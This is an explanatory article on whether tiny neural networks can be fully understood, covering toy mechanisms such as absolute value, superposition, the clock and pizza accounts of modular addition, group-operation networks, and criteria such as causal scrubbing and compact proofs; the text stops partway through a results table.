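# Can tiny neural networks be fully understood? Tying parameters to known mechanisms

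## What is inside a small network, and what counts as ground truth?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another, using adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets the parameters automatically, adjusting them a little at a time until the function does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a sentence. Large language models have billions or trillions of parameters. Researchers can read every one and record how each internal part of a model responds to a prompt, but these numbers "don't add up to an explanation", as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) puts it.

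Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe, in a way a person can follow, the computation inside a trained network that produces its behaviour. This work is needed because "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network's mechanisms as knowing them well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

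Some researchers work on networks small enough to print on a sheet or two of paper. *AlgZoo*, a collection from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. It seems possible to explain networks this small completely, though that depends partly on what "complete" means and partly on what an explanation can be checked against.

### Neurons, layers and training

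The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A network's parameters are its weights and biases. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it turns a particular input into an output. After training, the parameters stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

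Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, starts with neurons that have a step activation function, which outputs 1 if the sum of the weighted inputs and the bias is above zero, and 0 otherwise. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5, the sum is above zero only when both inputs are 1, so the neuron computes the logical operation AND. With a bias of −0.5, it computes OR instead. A single neuron can't compute "exactly one of the two" with any weights, because it can only divide its inputs with a straight line, but three neurons in two layers can.

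Networks with step functions are hard to train because a step's slope is zero almost everywhere, so it can't be used to tell which way to adjust a weight. A popular replacement is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.

A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs, and a hidden layer is a layer between the input and the output. Without the bend in the activation function, each layer would only multiply and add, so two layers in a row would be equivalent to one layer with different weights, as Hanada shows by multiplying them out.

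Training needs a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent works out, for each parameter θ, how the loss J would change if θ rose slightly, and then moves θ the other way:

θ → θ − ε · ∂J/∂θ

Here ε is a small number called the learning rate. Hanada compares the procedure to finding low ground in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. The ball may settle in a hollow that isn't the lowest, and where it settles can depend on where it started. The update rule also has no term for whether a person could follow the resulting computation.

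Three designs account for most of the networks in the chapters ahead. The multilayer perceptron is a plain stack of layers like those above. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running list of activations, its hidden state, which it updates at each step. In the recurrent networks that ARC studies, the update is

new state = ReLU(A · old state + B · next input)

and a third table of weights, C, turns the final state into an output. With two hidden neurons and sequences of two numbers, A has four entries, B has two and C has four, which makes ten parameters in all.

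The transformer, the design behind modern language models, keeps a list of activations, called the residual stream, for each position in a text. Attention modules move information between positions, and small multilayer perceptrons transform the information at each position separately. Each of these parts adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is a sum of contributions. Barez and colleagues explain that this additive structure lets researchers examine each part's contribution.

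### Reading a mechanism off the weights

The absolute value of a number, written |x|, is the number without its minus sign. Two ReLU neurons can compute it. Give the first an input weight of +1 and the second an input weight of −1, leave out the biases, and add the two outputs:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = 3, the first neuron outputs 3 and the second outputs 0, so the sum is 3. For x = −2, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 2, so the sum is 2. Someone who had never heard of absolute values could work this out from the four weights (+1 and −1 going in, +1 and +1 coming out). One neuron handles positive inputs and the other handles negative inputs, so at most one is active at a time. A computation like this, by which parts of a network produce its output, is called a mechanism.

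Gradient descent also produces this arrangement. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network with three inputs and six hidden neurons to output the absolute value of each input. For each input, the trained network had one neuron for positive values and one for negative values, and it added their outputs.

The match was exact only up to rescaling. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weight and halving its output weight does not change the result, because ReLU(2x) / 2 equals ReLU(x) for every x. The same mechanism can therefore have weights of 1 and 1, 2 and ½, or any other pair of positive numbers whose product is 1. Even in a network this simple, anyone interpreting the weights has to learn which differences to ignore.

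### Features, circuits, superposition and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations. In the absolute-value network, "how far x lies above zero" is a feature with its own neuron. Features often don't have their own neuron, and many researchers think of a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular pattern across several neurons. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular computation. The pair of neurons that handles one input in the six-neuron network is a small circuit.

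Superposition makes features untidy. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, which causes some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

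Features whose directions form a regular pentagon interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if they all have length 1, a feature with value 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 on the two directions farther away. A ReLU removes the negative readings, but the positive ones remain as errors unless a bias subtracts them. This interference is tolerable when features are rare, because two of them are seldom active together.

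Networks can also compute in this crowded state. In a larger version of the absolute-value experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network 100 inputs and 40 hidden neurons, though the clean solution would need 200. When inputs were rare enough, single neurons served several inputs, and the network still approximated the right answers. They traced how some of these shared neurons cancel one another's errors, but a recent review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that this establishes the mechanism only in the toy setting they inspected.

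Ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a network to see what changes, is the simplest way to test a claim about a mechanism. If the account of the two-neuron network is right, silencing the second neuron should leave the outputs for positive inputs unchanged and make the output 0 for every negative input, which is what happens.

Silencing experiments are harder to interpret when a network has spare parts. If either of two neurons is enough to trigger an answer, silencing just one changes nothing, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have switched off one component of a language model and seen others take over its function. *Not playing around*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, describes a study in which silencing one element at a time was misleading even in a network with a single hidden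 neuron. The researchers had to silence elements in combination.

### What there is to check an explanation against

Ground truth is an independently known fact that someone can use to check an explanation. The term covers several situations, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

Researchers often train a network on a known task, such as adding or finding the second-largest number in a list, so they know the right answer for every input. This lets them check whether the network is accurate, but it doesn't show how the network gets its answers.

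In scientific applications, researchers may know the law behind the data. Planetary orbits follow Newton's laws, for example, so researchers can ask whether a network trained on orbits contains anything like those laws. Accurate predictions do not guarantee that it does. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer that predicted orbits accurately but showed little tendency to extrapolate from the masses, velocities and positions that Newtonian mechanics uses. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the length of the history a transformer can use determines whether it forms a Newtonian model or one closer to Kepler's older, geometric account.

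The strongest kind of ground truth is knowledge of the mechanism itself, and the surest way to have it is to set the weights directly. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns readable programs into transformer weights, so researchers can check an interpretability method's results against a known mechanism. But such networks look unnatural. According to *InterpBench* (2024), most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition. *InterpBench* instead trains networks to follow a chosen circuit.

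For an ordinary language model, researchers have none of these. They can be certain only of the behaviour they measure. An explanation fails if it predicts behaviour that does not occur, but if its predictions are correct, researchers have no known mechanism to compare it with to confirm that the model works that way.

### Why the task does not give away the mechanism

It is tempting to think that a simple enough task has only one sensible solution, so that knowing the task is as good as knowing the mechanism. The absolute value is about as simple as tasks get, and it already has a second solution. Suppose the inputs always lie between −1 and 1, as they did in the experiments above. Then this formula also works:

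|x| = ReLU(x + 1) + 2 · ReLU(−x) − 1

For x = 0.5 it gives 1.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5, and for x = −0.5 it gives 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. It uses two neurons, like the first network, but the division of labour is different. The first neuron is active across the whole range and simply passes x along, shifted up by 1. The second corrects the result when x is negative. (The network that Elhage and colleagues trained could not have landed on this solution, because its hidden neurons had no biases.)

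Comparing the two networks' outputs on inputs between −1 and 1 cannot tell them apart, but an ablation can. With the neuron that reads −x silenced and an input of −0.5, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs −0.5. An input from outside the training range also distinguishes them. For x = −3, the first network gives the correct answer, 3, and the second gives 5. Mechanisms matter in practice because two networks that have always given the same outputs can behave differently as soon as conditions change.

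In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) made the same point with a richer task, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six algorithms for it. Four sort the list and inspect the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They wrote each algorithm into a transformer by hand and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were more than 96 percent accurate.

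The differences did show up in the activations. Sun and Toneva used a score that approaches 1 when two groups of networks have activations too similar to tell apart. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms.

The experiment proves that one task can have many mechanisms, but because people designed those six algorithms, it does not prove that training would ever produce more than one. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that training can, using modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. With the training data held fixed, small changes to the training settings or the starting weights led to qualitatively different algorithms.

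A multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough and the activation function is not a polynomial, a classic result that *Machine Learning* (2025) summarises. A network's design therefore rules out very few computations, and finding out which one it performs requires looking at the weights.

### Why researchers study small networks

Networks with few weights are far easier to inspect. A researcher can read all ten parameters of ARC's smallest second-largest-number network in a minute and test every claim about them with very little compute. For example, ablating neurons in every combination in a network with 6 hidden neurons means silencing 64 possible sets, which a laptop can do almost immediately. With 16 neurons there are 65,536 sets. With 40 there are about a trillion, which is too many to test exhaustively, even though the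 network is still tiny by commercial standards.

Small networks are also a fair place to test analysis tools. The Transmitter essay argues that if a method fails on a toy model, it is hard to see why it would work on a larger one. Success on a toy model is a less reliable guide, because some phenomena appear only at scale, as the essay concedes. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their own results that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

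ARC argues for starting with small networks because understanding one with a few hundred parameters should become fairly easy before anyone can fully understand one with billions. This argument does not require small networks to resemble large ones. Understanding small networks is not yet easy. ARC's researchers have put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network that picks out the second-largest of ten numbers. They know the task exactly, can see every weight, and have built a network by hand that does the task with 99 percent accuracy, but they still cannot fully explain the network that gradient descent produced.

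## What does a network trained on modular addition compute?

The best-known network that researchers have said they fully understand does modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number p, the modulus. With p = 5, for example, 3 + 4 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and wrote in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that they had fully reverse engineered its algorithm. Later work has largely confirmed which quantities the network uses, but researchers still disagree about how it combines them.

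### Grokking

The network reads a, b and an equals sign, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score. The network has 512 neurons, and its dimensions imply roughly 227,000 parameters, about 500 times as many as the ARC network that researchers have not yet managed to explain.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of them and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs, as a network that had memorised its examples would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Alethea Power and colleagues, who first reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022, named it grokking.

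The networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step. With enough training data, test loss fell together with training loss, without a delay.

### Addition as rotation

We can place the numbers from 0 to p − 1 around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. Each step from one number to the next covers k/p of a turn. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and sums wrap around modulo p automatically because p steps make k full turns.

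According to Nanda and colleagues, the network first converts its inputs into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it scores each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

This last step is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for a given c, so they can serve as weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, that is, when c is the right answer.

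For example, when p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4, each step is 72 degrees, so a is at 216 degrees and b is at 288. Their sum is 504 degrees, which is the same direction as 144 degrees, the position of the number 2. The answer c = 2 therefore scores cos(0) = 1. The answers c = 1 and c = 3 are each 72 degrees away and score 0.309. The other two answers score −0.809.

With p = 113, the margin is very small. At k = 1, the runner-up is only 1/113 of a turn from the right answer and scores about 0.998, so a slight error in the weights could put it ahead. Switching to another frequency only changes which wrong answers come close. At k = 14, for instance, eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn, so the answers 8 above and 8 below the right one also score about 0.998.

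The network avoids this problem by adding several cosines, each of which gives near-top scores to different wrong answers. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five cosines had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 places away on either side, would score about 2.6.

### The evidence for five frequencies

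A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, which shows how much of each frequency the list contains. The table of weights that encodes the input numbers contained a noticeable amount of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those six. A weighted sum of the five predicted cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores.

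Ablations gave stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent. Nanda and colleagues also kept only the part of the neurons' activations that lay along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and the loss halved. When they removed that part and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the roughly 4.7 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

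This evidence leaves little doubt that the network relies on these five frequencies, but it is weaker evidence about the intermediate multiplication step. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula containing products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), at a single frequency, explained more than 85 percent of the variance in the neuron's output. But a ReLU neuron has no operation for multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb), and the formula doesn't explain how the neurons produce that output.

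Nanda and colleagues also used the frequencies to trace how the mechanism formed during training. They tracked the general solution by measuring the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and memorisation by measuring the training loss with those frequencies removed. The network memorised for about the first 1,400 passes. The general mechanism then grew until about pass 9,400, while test performance barely changed. Test performance jumped only in the last phase, which lasted until about pass 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised solution. These measurements require knowing the final frequencies, so they cannot be used to predict when a new network will grok.

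In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one that differ in efficiency under weight decay. Researchers used this account to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising, and "semi-grokking", in which a network generalises only partly. They then observed both effects.

Research from 2026 suggests that much of the general solution is present early. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how weight decay prunes a cluttered set of frequencies into a clean one. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons trained on data with so many wrong labels that the networks never generalised. The researchers extracted the phase, or shift, of each wave in the weights and used these phases to build idealised networks. The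 idealised networks reached 95.8 percent accuracy, compared with 0.40 percent for the originals. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. This may be slightly too strong, because the researchers supplied the clean waves themselves, but the result does show that the weights already held the phases.

Waves can represent modular addition, but this does not guarantee that gradient descent will find them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) says earlier studies had not fully explained why it does.

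### The clock and the pizza

Zhong and colleagues named the rotation mechanism the "clock" and asked what would happen if a network lacked an easy way to multiply. Attention can provide one because it scales the information it moves by amounts that depend on the input. They therefore trained some transformers, with p = 59, whose attention was fixed and could only add the two inputs in constant proportions.

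These networks learned the task perfectly and still arranged their inputs in circles, but they did not fit the clock formula. The researchers proposed another algorithm, the "pizza". It starts by averaging the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it:

average = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same answer have averages on the same line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into slices. The line's angle is half of the one the network needs, so the next step has to double it. Absolute values, which pairs of ReLU neurons can compute, do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The final score is

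|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

Unlike the clock's score for the right answer, the pizza's depends on how far apart a and b are. Modulo 5 with k = 1, the sums 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all equal 2. A clock gives that answer a score of 1 each time, but a pizza gives it 1, 0.809 and 0.309. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre and provides no information about the answer, so a pizza network needs other frequencies to determine the answer for such pairs.

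Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the fixed-attention network. When they isolated single circles in its inputs, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75 percent. The network's accuracy was 32.8 percent with one circle and 91.4 percent with three, while a network with ordinary attention kept 100 percent accuracy with three. As the researchers gradually increased attention from the fixed setting to the ordinary one, the trained networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza-like to clock-like behaviour.

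The pizza account also left a step unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling by running the neurons on every possible input, but did not work out how the neurons' weights produce it. That paper interprets the step as a kind of numerical integration. Many networks also fit neither account. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that had mastered the task arranged their inputs in circles by Zhong and colleagues' strict measure. Among transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 percent.

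### From addition to permutations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of things that can be combined and undone. Another group, S5, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, which are combined by doing one rearrangement after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks use the same algorithm for every finite group.

Their idea uses representations, which assign a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. For modular addition, the matrix for a is a rotation by the angle wa, and its four entries are sines and cosines. On this account, a network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for a combined with b and the inverse of c. For modular addition that trace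 is 2·cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock is a special case.

The evidence was similar to that for the clock. In a network trained on S5, two representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores. The sign representation records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation uses 4-by-4 matrices. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the product matrix for the standard representation, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55. Yet this part made up only 11.3 percent of the variance in the relevant neurons, while terms that depended on only one input made up more than three quarters.

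In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task but reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that it multiplied matrices, apart from the trivial case of the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. They noticed that most neurons responded with only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, such as the 24 permutations that leave object 5 where it is. Applying the same extra permutation after each of these gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that move object 5 to place 1.

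One of their example neurons can be read as testing whether the combined permutation moves object 5 to place 1. The permutation applied first moves object 5 to some place, and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for places 1 to 5 respectively. The permutation applied next moves the object in some place to place 1, and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 in the same order. The contributions sum to zero only when the two places match, which means object 5 ends up in place 1. The ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs a partner neuron with the signs reversed, and together the pair computes the total's absolute value. Repeating this test for each of the five objects and five places is enough to identify any of the 120 permutations.

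Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Flipping the sign of one permutation's contribution cut accuracy to zero, and flipping both signs left it unchanged, as the account predicts. Replacing every ReLU with an absolute value made the networks slightly better. They argued that matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect this improvement, and that most of the earlier evidence fit cosets equally well. For example, the scores correlate with traces because counting shared cosets gives nearly the same numbers.

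In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both teams had overlooked. In the standard representation of S5, each matrix shuffles five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, just as the corresponding permutation shuffles five objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found similar sets of vectors in the weights they examined. Each neuron uses a pair of vectors from one set to calculate one number from the first input and one from the second, then applies a ReLU to the difference.

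This explains both earlier teams' findings. The numbers come from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, and each takes only a few values that are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had said. But the neuron never multiplies one input's matrix by the other's, and the coset account did not specify which values the neurons should take or how the output weights should use them.

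The new account also explained why networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, which had surprised Chughtai and colleagues. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other. With a neuron for every pair of vectors, the standard representation's circuit needs 25 neurons and the other's needs 100.

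### One algorithm behind all of them?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) brought cosets back to the study of modular addition in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 5 is even and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, it must be 4. Each condition narrows the answer to a coset, and 4 is the only number in both cosets.

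A prime modulus such as 113 has no useful cosets, so one proposal is that networks use approximate ones. At frequency 14, numbers 8 apart sit next to each other on the circle, so a neuron that responds strongly to the answer c also responds to c ± 8 and c ± 16. Another frequency groups c with different numbers. Adding the neurons' contributions across frequencies singles out c, much as intersecting exact cosets would.

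The account predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For p = 113, the theorem implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of separating the right answer from every wrong one by a tenth of the top score. A modulus ten times larger requires six frequencies for the same guarantee. In the trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically.

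They also explained part of the missing multiplication step. In the first layer, the input to each ReLU is approximately a wave in a plus a wave in b. Products of waves appear only after the ReLU is applied to that sum. In multilayer perceptrons, replacing the neurons with fitted waves of this simple kind preserved 100 percent test accuracy, though later transformer layers needed more complicated formulas.

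Several of the same researchers went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) and argued that the clock does not occur naturally. They examined the totals entering the ReLUs in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In a true clock, all pairs with the same answer should already be at the same point on a circle. Both networks showed a filled disc instead, as the pizza account predicts, and hundreds of newly trained networks followed the same pattern. A fourth design, which kept the two inputs separate instead of adding them, produced a doughnut-shaped surface, and the disc is a projection of that surface.

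This is good evidence against the idea that attention does the multiplying before the neurons receive their input, but the two kinds of network still differ. Zhong and colleagues had measured how similarly the scores respond to small changes in each of the two inputs, and found a similarity of 99 percent in their pizza network and 33 percent in their clock network. Whether these are two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail an algorithm includes. McCracken and colleagues chose a template general enough to cover both, so it leaves out how a particular network's weights implement it. They could not say how many neurons each frequency needs, or why adding a layer or a trainable input table cuts the number of frequencies from about half the modulus to a handful.

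Their suggestion that approximate cosets appear in every group is still a conjecture. The theory has advanced furthest for groups in which order does not matter. Every finite group of this kind is a combination of modular additions, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses this fact to extend the analysis of how training finds waves to these groups. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studies a task the theory does not cover, multiplication with a composite modulus, where some multiplications cannot be undone. For example, 2 × 3 and 4 × 3 both give 0 modulo 6.

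### Why ablations did not settle the dispute

The ablations or interventions reported with each original account turned out as predicted, but rival accounts often predicted the same results. For example, removing a frequency damages both the clock and pizza algorithms, and removing the standard representation from an S5 network also removes the coset structure that depends on it.

Wu and colleagues tested this weakness by taking the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset explanation and repeating them on a network for which that explanation could not be right. The results pointed in the same direction as before. An intervention of this kind can refute an explanation if it fails, but its success is much weaker evidence that the explanation is right.

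Zhong and colleagues exposed gaps in earlier explanations by changing the architecture, and Stander and colleagues did so by examining the raw values entering the neurons before translating them into representations. The choice of coordinates can also mislead. Earlier researchers had reported that networks trained on modular multiplication used every frequency, whereas networks trained on addition used only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the order in which they had listed the numbers. Multiplying powers of the same number means adding their exponents. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat, so 3 × 4 becomes 2³ × 2² = 2⁵, which is 2. When the numbers are listed in order of exponent, the clock seen in addition reappears.

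Wu and colleagues tested their account by trying to derive from it a guaranteed accuracy for each of 100 trained networks. The guarantee was at least 95 percent for 45 of them and useless for about half. When they inspected the failures, they found that many of the networks departed from the proposed mechanism. In some, a vector that should have been the same across a whole circuit varied from neuron to neuron, and in others certain pairs of vectors had no neuron. The coset account on its own yielded no useful guarantee for any network.

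## When is an explanation of a network complete?

Researchers have proposed several standards for when an explanation of a network is complete, and each one accepts some poor explanations or rejects some good ones. Nanda and colleagues were satisfied with fitted waves and ablations, while Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also wanted a guaranteed accuracy.

### Resampling what should not matter

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with another value. If the neuron normally outputs about 5, replacing that with zero can push the later layers into a state that never came up in training, and the damage is then weak evidence of what the neuron does. Causal scrubbing instead uses the neuron's activation on another input, so every replacement is a value that the network produces.

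Any hypothesis about a mechanism implies that some activations can be swapped without changing the network's behaviour, and Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests the hypothesis by making those swaps. The experimenter first writes down which property of the input each part of the network is supposed to carry. For each part, they pick a random input that shares this property with the original input, and copy the part's activation from there. Parts with no role in the hypothesis get activations from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before. A common score is the percentage of loss recovered, which is 100 if the scrubbed network does as well as the intact one and 0 if it does no better than a chosen baseline.

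A two-neuron network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One hypothesis is that the first neuron carries only how far x lies above zero. If so, the experimenter can run the network on −2 and replace the neuron's activation with the one from −7. Both activations are 0, so the output stays at 2. A cruder hypothesis is that the neuron carries only whether x is positive. If so, replacing its activation for 3 with the one from 0.5 should also leave the output unchanged. Instead the output drops from 3 to 0.5, which refutes this hypothesis.

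Vague hypotheses pass scrubbing much more easily. Suppose the hypothesis is only that the network as a whole computes |x|. The experimenter may replace the run on 3 with the run on −3. The output is the same, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score even though it describes no mechanism. Scrubbing can also correct some wrong answers while spoiling some right ones, and these changes can cancel out in the average loss.

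Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a part's causal relevance, which an intervention can show, from its causal role, which often remains unresolved. In their example from zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts a bird's song, but permanently destroying that region disrupts it only temporarily. Sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream, so it doesn't isolate what the region itself does. In language models, how much other components compensate for an ablated one varies with the input.

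Extra criteria help somewhat. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit has no unnecessary parts. But a circuit could pass all three tests even if no one knows what each of its parts computes.

### Matching every step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, require the explanation to match the network all the way through. In their framework, an explanation is a readable program. The analyst cuts the network into blocks and the program into the same number of steps, and supplies two translations, one from activations into the program's symbols and one back again. The explanation then has to meet four conditions, each with a probability of at least 1 − ε on a random input:

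- When the network and the program run side by side from the start, the translated activations equal the program's values after every step.
- When a single step of the program receives the network's own translated activations, its result matches what the network's next block produces.
- When the program replaces the first few blocks of the network, the network's final answer stays the same.
- When the program replaces any one block on its own, the final answer stays the same.

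Longer stretches need their own conditions because errors can build up. If every step is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, a program with 20 steps may be wrong on as many as 20 percent, and with 100 steps the single-step checks guarantee nothing. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the evidence that Nanda and colleagues gave for modular addition covers only single steps and does not measure the accumulated error. They also object that causal scrubbing compares final outputs without directly checking that the intermediate steps correspond.

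For a new test case, they trained a transformer with two blocks on a logic problem called 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which is true when at least one of two conditions holds. The formula "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" is satisfiable, for example by making x₀ true and the other two variables false. The formula "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₀ or not x₁) and (not x₀ or x₁) and (not x₀ or not x₁)" is unsatisfiable because its clauses can't all be true at once. The transformer had to tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. The dataset contained a million of each, with ten clauses and up to five variables per formula.

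The network's first block groups the symbols into clauses, and its second block evaluates the formula under different assignments of true and false. This is cruder than the known efficient methods for 2-SAT, which work for any number of variables, but five variables allow only 32 assignments. Attention patterns were enough to interpret the first block but not the second, so the researchers used an algorithm to fit decision trees (flow charts of yes-or-no questions) to the second block's computation. They then presented evidence that the whole explanation met the four conditions.

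The analyst can check these conditions quickly by running random inputs and counting violations. If 300 inputs produce no violations, the error rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but a test of that size would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million inputs. A more basic weakness is that the four conditions allow a program that simply lists the right result of every step for every input. Palumbo and colleagues leave the analyst to judge whether a program is readable, and they describe their conditions as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

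### Shorter proofs from better explanations

A list like that would be enormous, and *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) makes length part of the test. Someone who understands why a network is accurate should be able to prove that it is without trying every input. On this view, a better explanation gives a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

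In one experiment, 151 small transformers learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92 percent. Each had one attention module and no multilayer perceptron. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, so the largest number dominates, and the network copies what it attends to.

A brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) sequences, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. It can show that the network handles 10, 30, 50, 20 correctly by checking only simpler sequences such as 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20, which keep the largest number and the last number and contain at most one other value. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of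 its fourth power.

To get below cubic scaling, Gross and colleagues grouped all numbers well below the maximum and always assumed the worst of them, which they call a pessimal ablation. Causal scrubbing fills the unexplained parts with typical values, but a proof must hold for the most damaging values possible. They tried 102 proof strategies. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
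|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Quadratic | about 2²¹ | 28.3% |

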